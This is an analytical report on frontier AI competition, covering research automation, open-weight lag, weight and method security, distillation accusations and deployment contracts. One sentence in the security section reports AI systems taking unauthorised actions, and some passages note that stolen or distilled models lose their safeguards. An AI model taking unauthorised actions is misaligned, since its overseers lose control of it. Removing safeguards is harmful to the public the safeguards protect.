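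Good checkers are hard to make. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 programming tasks, after an audit of 138 of them found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set was presumably lower. But the 82 faulty tasks are still 16 per cent of the set, which professional programmers had already checked by hand. A model trained on such a task can lose its reward for a correct solution.

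Buyers have similar trouble with the data they pay for. Huxiu describes developers testing purchased data by training with and without it, then blacklisting suppliers whose data is poor. These tests also use compute. Huxiu also mentions claims that some experts have put their names on data that a model wrote.

In some fields, software can check a model's output easily and almost without error. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 without any human games, because the rules determine who has won. Proof-checking software can similarly verify formal mathematics, and automatic tests can check code, though less reliably. A developer with plenty of compute can make a lot of progress in these fields without buying data. For legal advice or a business plan, no program can determine whether the answer was good, so the developer has to pay experts to judge it, train another model to imitate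 their judgement, or wait to see how the advice turns out.

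## Frontier models, research methods and researchers

Developers now use existing models at many stages of making new ones. A reward model, for example, is trained to imitate experts' judgement, so a developer can pay for the experts' time once and then grade millions of answers automatically. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Since then, Epoch AI notes, developers have come to rely heavily on reward models, distillation, synthetic data and extra training in reasoning. In most of these methods, one model produces or grades the material that another learns from.

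### Models as research equipment

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, largely because Claude was writing it. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, and its tests of research work are more informative.

With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

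Claude agents have also run a whole project on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a compute cost of about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring guide, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

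Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model's proposal was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the results show that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than the researchers.

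Owning such a tool is worth more than renting it, because the owner can use it before release, for any kind of research, at the cost of running it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month in October 2026. The work costs OpenAI less than those prices, unless the agents take up computing capacity that it could have sold.

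### Weights, methods and knowledge of what failed

A leading developer has the weights of its models, the methods it used to train them, and people who remember what didn't work. A rival that obtained only one of these would still lack much of what it needs.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them in full, and the developer can't take them back. If the developer keeps them private, rivals have to steal them or approximate the model through distillation. Even a complete copy of the weights doesn't show rivals how to train a better successor.

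Methods spread within months, often without anyone leaking them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. The release of o1 showed competitors that the approach worked, so they could put money and staff into it with much less risk.

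Knowledge of failures spreads most slowly. Researchers seldom publish methods that didn't work, and nobody can work them out from a finished model. Someone who has watched a promising idea fail in a large training run can save a new employer the cost of trying it. Published methods evidently leave a great deal to find out, since the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI can read everything their competitors publish, yet use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

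### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight developers mostly follow the frontier by copying, distilling or rediscovering what the leaders did, so their lag roughly shows how long a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first public closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a benchmark index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

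The measured lag depends heavily on the date. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. SemiAnalysis describes similar cycles in earlier years. DeepSeek V3 nearly caught up with GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 on a composite of four tests to GPT-4o's 95.5.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares slightly older open models and puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through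 most of 2025. A model that far behind can still do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned unreleased security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten months when they are private. A likely explanation is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to do well on them. Raschka's figure of three months may therefore be too low.

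Raschka and Barry both compare only public models, because outsiders can't test a model that its developer hasn't released. The true lag is

public lag + time the closed model spent in-house − time the open model spent in-house

If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for two months before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi for one month before publishing the weights, the true lag at Kimi's release was about three months instead of two. Leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, including one from November that scored well above Fable 5.2, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

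A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in capability. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a follower that stays three months behind is twice as far behind in capability.

### How much progress comes from methods

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. In December, he published the company's internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

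That is a small amount of work for a company of Anthropic's size. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Together they could do 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ / (1.19 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 210,000 seconds

or about two and a half days. A real run takes much longer because the chips are in different places and most are busy with other work, but the final run clearly accounts for only a small part of what Anthropic does with its compute.

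Outside estimates give algorithms a large share too. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite that figure alongside older estimates of about threefold, and report that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Since the two kinds of growth multiply, their logarithms add, and the share due to algorithms is

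ln(efficiency growth) / [ln(efficiency growth) + ln(compute growth)]

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of progress from algorithms | Time for efficiency gains to offset a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 44 per cent | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 56 per cent | 15 months |

The last column shows how long a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need to match today's leading model if it had access to all the latest methods. The true share for algorithms may be higher than the table suggests. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says that people often overestimate the compute behind Claude, which leads them to underestimate its efficiency.

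Some of these gains come from later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

"Algorithms" in these estimates also includes better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs. Knowing how to collect and filter text may therefore be more valuable than a better architecture.

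Patel and Han's two gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. This is far below the other estimates, partly because Patel and Han tested only public methods and only pretraining. Scale probably matters too, since their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵.

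### Why developers still need so much compute

Better methods can replace a lot of hardware, but finding them also takes a lot of compute. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI. Some of that paid for serving customers, and much of the rest paid for the search for better methods. Epoch AI also reports that most of AI developers' compute spending goes to experiments, and Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A method that works only at large scale can't be found with small experiments, and a developer that can afford only small training runs would gain little from it anyway.

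The division between methods and compute is somewhat artificial, because an efficiency gain counts as algorithmic progress this year even if a developer spent a billion dollars on compute last year to find it. A company with more compute can therefore expect to have better methods later.

Historically, the major methods have mostly come from developers with a lot of compute. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size. DeepSeek is the best counterexample, because it had far fewer chips but found influential ways to reduce the memory that models need and to simplify reinforcement learning. A small developer has a reason to look for savings because its compute is scarce, and it can try risky ideas because a failed run costs it less.

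Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute spending. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were only four months behind on average, as measured by Epoch AI's general capability index. Training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, so a four-month lag equals about a threefold difference in effective compute. Followers seem to close part of the gap through copying and distillation, and part of the leaders' extra spending goes to serving customers rather than to research.

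Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they report this division, along with how much of their research is done by AI systems.

### Many developers in two countries

By Akimitsu's count of model releases, the concentration index is about 490 for developers, equivalent to some 20 equal-sized organisations, and about 5,500 for countries, equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized countries. The country index is higher because many companies make models, but most of them are in China or the United States. Chinese developers released 48 per cent of the models in 2025, which adds 48², or 2,304 points, to the country index. If twelve companies had released those models in equal shares of 4 per cent, they would have added only 12 × 4², or 192 points, to the developer index.

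Comparing 490 with 5,500 exaggerates the contrast, however, because the first figure is for 2025, when the country index was about 4,000, and the second covers only part of 2026 and only 23 models. If two countries had made all 23, a split of 15 to 8 would give an index of about 5,460. Adding five more models later from the country with eight would lower it to about 5,030. The list's compilers may also add well-known models first, which would favour whichever country had more of them early in the year. The apparent rise in the country index since 2025 is therefore weak evidence that model-making has become more concentrated.

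According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Compute helps explain this pattern. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Those shares are based on where the chips are, not who owns them. Money also matters, since China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. A new American developer can draw on the same investors, cloud companies and pool of experienced researchers as established ones.

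### How researchers carry knowledge

When researchers change jobs, they take methods and knowledge of what failed with them. Leading developers can pay a great deal to attract them. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

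Some researchers have also taken their knowledge from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute. But far more people move from universities with little compute to companies with a lot. Hiring therefore spreads knowledge among the leaders and to some newcomers, but it doesn't consistently help organizations that are behind.

When a group leaves to start a new company, it can take its combined knowledge with it. Anthropic began this way in 2021, when a group left OpenAI to found it. The group included Kaplan and McCandlish, who had both worked on OpenAI's original paper on scaling laws. The founders couldn't take OpenAI's weights or chips, but they knew which kinds of training run were worth paying for. They still had to raise the money, and a similar group would need much more today.

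Employers can do little to stop such departures. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law prohibits taking code and documents but is much harder to apply to a researcher's general sense of what is likely to fail.

Automation could make departures less damaging to employers. When Claude runs an experiment, the result goes into Anthropic's files, which later models can search even if no researcher remembers the result. As agents do more of the work, each person who leaves will probably know a smaller share of what the company has learned. But a thief can copy the files far more easily than a rival can hire the whole research team.

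## Security of model weights, research secrets and data centres

A developer has exclusive use of its weights and research files only until someone copies them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. It may have cost billions of dollars to make, so security determines how long that spending gives the developer something its rivals don't have.

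### What a rival gains

| Loss | What the taker gains | What the taker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A complete copy of one model | The methods for training a successor |
| Stolen methods | Better and cheaper training of its own models | The compute and data to use them |
| Distillation through ordinary access | Examples from which its own model can learn | The weights and the methods |
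| Physical damage to a data centre | No technology, but a weaker competitor | All of the above |

A thief with enough compute can use stolen weights immediately and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. But Anthropic replaced its leading model within five months in 2026, so the thief's copy would soon be outdated, and they would need to steal again to keep up.

Stolen methods stay useful for longer than stolen weights because they also improve the thief's next model. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of six each year, a full year of secret methods helps a rival as much as having six times the training compute. The gain is usually smaller because competitors rediscover many methods within months.

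Developers also have to guard against their own AI systems, which sometimes take actions that nobody has authorised.

### RAND's five levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
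| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A single professional | $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of a report by Nevo and colleagues, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack in the report. Irregular is a security company, and its chief executive was one of the report's co-authors. Nevo and colleagues concluded that stopping the strongest attackers would take far more investment than developers were on course to make.

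*Security*, a talk posted by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers still don't publish which level they meet. It adds that some weights were still on researchers' own computers, including laptops. Anthropic warns that a determined state might get past the protections on Mythos 5, which implies that the company falls short of level 5. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended roughly level 2 for models that could greatly help someone build biological weapons, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

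Governments have set looser requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Neither law uses RAND's levels. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the US government has not designated data centres as critical infrastructure, which would trigger federal coordination of their security.

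A first standard for level 5 appeared only in May 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims for data-centre rules that developers can keep updating and that reduce productivity as little as possible.

### Methods are harder to lock up than weights

A company can keep its weights in a few heavily guarded places, but its researchers need to talk about their methods to do their jobs. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's approach to cover what they call algorithmic insights. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal an important insight.

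Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what the job requires and few people or systems hold a complete insight. The lowest two of their five levels extend ordinary corporate security. The third adds formal classification, separate networks and checks on suppliers and insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. They leave each organisation to decide which secrets warrant such measures by weighing an insight's value and potential harm against the burden of protecting it.

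### The price of the highest level

There seems to be no public estimate of the total cost of level 5. Much of it would depend on whether developers can upgrade their existing data centres. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a 2025 study of data-centre espionage, warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because their owners can't retrofit them. A site the size of Colossus 2 could bring in $15 to $18 billion a year, so closing it for six months of security work would mean losing $7.5 to $9 billion in revenue, on top of the cost of the work. That is a good reason to plan for security during construction, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends.

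The cost in research speed is just as uncertain, but Whitfill and Wu's formula gives a sense of scale. Suppose that vetting, separate networks and limits on conversation make researchers 20 per cent less productive. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of 1, research output falls to

0.8^0.5 ≈ 0.89

of its old level. The developer loses 11 per cent of its output, or about 1.27 months of progress a year. If isolation also left a fifth of its research compute unusable, it would lose 20 per cent.

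Now suppose that a theft would wipe out the developer's entire lead. The precautions protect the lead, on average, only if

p · L > 1.27

where L is the lead in months and p is how much the precautions reduce the yearly probability of such a theft. With a six-month lead, they must reduce it by at least 21 percentage points. With a three-month lead, they must reduce it by 42 points, which is a lot to ask of any precaution.

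This calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. A developer bears the commercial loss from a theft, but if criminals or a hostile state misused the model, other people would suffer most of the damage. Companies therefore have too little reason to pay for the highest level of security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem and proposes a national programme. According to IFP, the American think tank that published the proposal, the programme would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings.

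### Accusations against Chinese developers

Distillation doesn't require a break-in, and much of it is uncontroversial. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil models for research. The dispute concerns competitors who distil a developer's models covertly and against its terms.

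In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The paper attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and said the company switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

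Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, contains much larger figures. The last column assumes that Alibaba and Moonshot were active on every day of the three months:

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Period in 2026 | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
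| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic also named MiniMax again and SenseTime, which it says bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

These totals include more than training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers without telling them where the answers came from. If so, confidential data from Chinese companies and a Russian government agency ended up with an American developer. Zhipu used most of its exchanges with Claude to clean up material it had already collected.

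On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions of V3, and only after the period the agencies give. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 by late July, so Moonshot had less than two months to do this.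 Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot using mostly Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it mentions was by Zhipu.

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique and said American companies had distilled Chinese models. This is a fair point about double standards, but it doesn't rebut the charge of fake accounts.

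Other critics questioned the accusers' evidence and motives. When American officials accused Moonshot in July of stealing intellectual property, researchers replied that nobody had shown proof and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A former dean of SenseTime's research institute accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). A commentator on Huxiu argues that Anthropic used one phrase, "distillation attack", for breach of contract, fraud and the transfer of users' data to encourage legislation. The commentator also calls the Chinese founders politically foolish for handing Anthropic the material.

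Anthropic's account is detailed, and in February the company said it had traced some of the activity to individual researchers and senior staff. But outsiders can't inspect its records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model is far less certain.

### What distillation can and cannot transfer

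In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model, the student, to reduce

loss = − average of log S(y | x)

Here x is a request, y is the stronger model's answer, and S(y | x) is the probability that the student would give that answer. The student learns to answer as the stronger model would. It gets no direct practice on requests that nobody sent to the stronger model, and the answers don't reveal how the other company trained its model.

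The student model can still generalise well beyond its examples. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can greatly improve coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies allegedly collected. Distillation can also help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the examples contain little about those subjects, and the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the student.

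Distillation is cheap compared with the research it copies. Suppose that each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The total is about 300 billion tokens. At $25 per million, Anthropic's list price for output from recent Opus models, they would cost $7.5 million, and Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter was almost $10 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so for a student that uses 32 billion weights at a time,

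6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.8 × 10²² operations

A thousand H100 chips could do this in less than two days.

The arithmetic suggests that the distillation step needs few advanced chips, although Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires them and that chip controls therefore limit it. The controls matter more for training the model that the student starts from. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as in this example. Reinforcement learning and serving customers also need a lot of compute.

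A distilled model is usually weaker than the original. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, conceded in an April memo that such models don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A follower also can't copy a model's answers until it can use the model, so distillation alone can't put it ahead, though it can help it stay within months of the leaders.

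The agencies probably go too far in calling distillation the core of Chinese AI development. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they mainly copied other models. In 2023, ByteDance reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

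### What developers do about it

Anthropic bans accounts it links to distillation, asks customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and shares information with other developers. Claude also now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes transcripts less useful for training other models.

Such measures can divert copying to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because of its safeguards, then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker. This supports the case for sharing intelligence, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend.

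The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. This could spoil the distillers' training data, but honest customers who were wrongly suspected would also get worse answers without knowing why. If 1 in 1,000 honest customers were wrongly flagged, a service with 10 million honest customers would mislead 10,000 of them.

### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. Amazon confirmed structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. Iranian state media said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center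 Warfare*.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide, so an adversary can find and damage part of a country's AI capability, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes. Owners can reinforce buildings, put them underground or install air defences. These measures are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

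The Brookings researchers are especially concerned about the frontier data centres that the United States agreed in May 2025 to help build in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They identify four risks of building abroad: theft or sabotage, the host country's laws, dependence on the host, and physical attack. A host government may be able to force a company to disclose data or change its operations. If many important data centres end up in one country, its government could use them as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, because moving them would be slow and expensive.

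The United States keeps some control over American companies and chips abroad, but it can't inspect a foreign building or vet the staff without the host's consent. Lawfare notes that American regulators could set security standards for data centres at home but have no jurisdiction over those overseas. Both the American and host governments can therefore interrupt the work of a data centre in the Gulf. The host's leverage is also limited, because seizing a site would probably end the host's supply of American chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended continuing to build in the Gulf, with security measures and safeguards to keep the host countries from overtaking the United States in compute.

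Brookings leaves open the option of running some data centres abroad. A nearby data centre answers users' requests faster, whereas a training run can take place almost anywhere. So a company could serve ordinary models from the Gulf and keep its training runs and most sensitive weights in the United States. The Brookings paper, which Google's charitable arm helped fund, sets out questions for later research and doesn't estimate how likely any of these dangers are.

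Protecting weights and protecting compute also call for opposite choices about location. Every data centre that serves a model needs a copy of the weights. If each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing its copy in a year, the chance that at least one of n sites does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 20 sites, this is 18 per cent. Fewer sites would make theft less likely, but each attack or power failure would disable a larger share of the company's compute.

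### When more security does harm

The cost of high security doesn't shrink in proportion to the size of the company. If a government required measures costing $1 billion a year, Anthropic would pay about 1.5 per cent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a developer with $2 billion in revenue would pay half of its revenue. A law that required every developer of a capable model to keep its weights secret would also end open-weight releases, which many small companies and universities rely on.

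Secrecy can hide dangerous work as well as valuable work. When only a few people know about an experiment, fewer can notice that it is going wrong or warn anyone outside. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's assessment show how much a company can withhold. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing. British officials reportedly feared that American protectionism was the reason, so this isn't a clear case of security preventing oversight. Developers can reduce the conflict between security and oversight by letting vetted outsiders work inside the secure area, but the developers then decide who gets in and what they may publish.

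Governments gain power over developers too. A company that wants protection from foreign intelligence agencies will probably need its own government's help with vetting staff, sharing intelligence and securing buildings. Officials who can grant a clearance can also delay or withdraw it, and a researcher without one can't work on the most advanced models. Once a government treats a model as a strategic asset, it has a reason to control who may use it. In 2026, the US government temporarily used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the same Financial Times report.

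## Deployment rights: who may run, sell, restrict or withdraw a model

A company can secure a model's weights and have enough chips to run it, but still lack permission to sell it. Permission comes from contracts, licences and laws, and several parties often each hold part of it.

### Seven rights in one model

What looks like a single right to deploy a model is a bundle of at least seven: to run it internally, offer it to others, host it, modify it, train other models on its outputs, decide who may use it, and withdraw it. The usual holders depend on how the developer distributes the model:

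| Right | Closed model, sold directly | Closed model, served by a cloud company | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it internally | Developer | Developer and any licensed partner | Anyone with enough compute |
| Offer it to others | Developer | Developer and cloud company | Anyone, within the licence |
| Host it | Developer, often on rented chips | Cloud company | Anyone with enough compute |
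| Modify it | Developer | Developer and any licensed partner | Anyone, within the licence |
| Train on its outputs | Developer, and customers within limits | Developer, and customers within limits | Anyone, within the licence |
| Restrict its users | Developer | Developer and cloud company | Each host, for its own users |
| Withdraw it | Developer | Developer or cloud company, depending on the contract | In practice, nobody |

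Governments can override most of the entries for closed models, and a few of those for open ones.

### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the two had an exclusive partnership until April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The companies have published the main terms of three recent versions of their agreement, from January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). In the table, Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and the API is the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

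| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2030 | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell its API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except to US national-security customers | Any cloud, but usually on Azure first |
| New computing capacity for OpenAI | Microsoft has first refusal | No first refusal; OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
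| Revenue sharing | Both companies pay | Continues until AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was an awkward condition to put in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because the term has no agreed definition and OpenAI would decide when to declare it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. The following April they removed the link between AGI and the revenue share, so OpenAI now pays the share regardless of what its technology achieves.

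Exclusivity had become hard to maintain by then. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute Amazon's deal with OpenAI but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The day after the April amendment, OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon's cloud would offer OpenAI's models, as Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reports.

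The October terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's model weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning them, so it can host and adapt the models itself. Microsoft could presumably keep the models in products such as Copilot through 2032, even if the two companies fell out and OpenAI wanted to withdraw them. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's technology in its own attempt to build AGI. Until someone declared AGI, the resulting models had to stay below certain compute thresholds, but these were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

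Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods, were due to end sooner, in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI counted models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as part of this research, but also said that the research excluded model weights. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a model consists mostly of its weights. If the first statement governs, OpenAI could shorten Microsoft's access to a model by never releasing it. Microsoft's April statement covers only models and products, so it is unclear what happened to the research terms.

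OpenAI may now sell its models on any cloud, but it has already promised Microsoft a very large part of its own computing budget. Microsoft's commercial agreements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, including cloud services and the revenue share, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, a Polish report on Microsoft's annual accounts. At that rate, OpenAI would take more than ten years to spend the $250 billion it has promised for cloud services.

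### Who controls a model on someone else's cloud

When a business uses an OpenAI model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, Amazon runs the model on its own machines with its own inference software. Customers can choose the region where Amazon processes their data. Amazon doesn't require them to share data with OpenAI, and nobody uses their requests to train models. OpenAI decides how to train the model and which versions to offer, but gives up usage records it might have collected in its own app.

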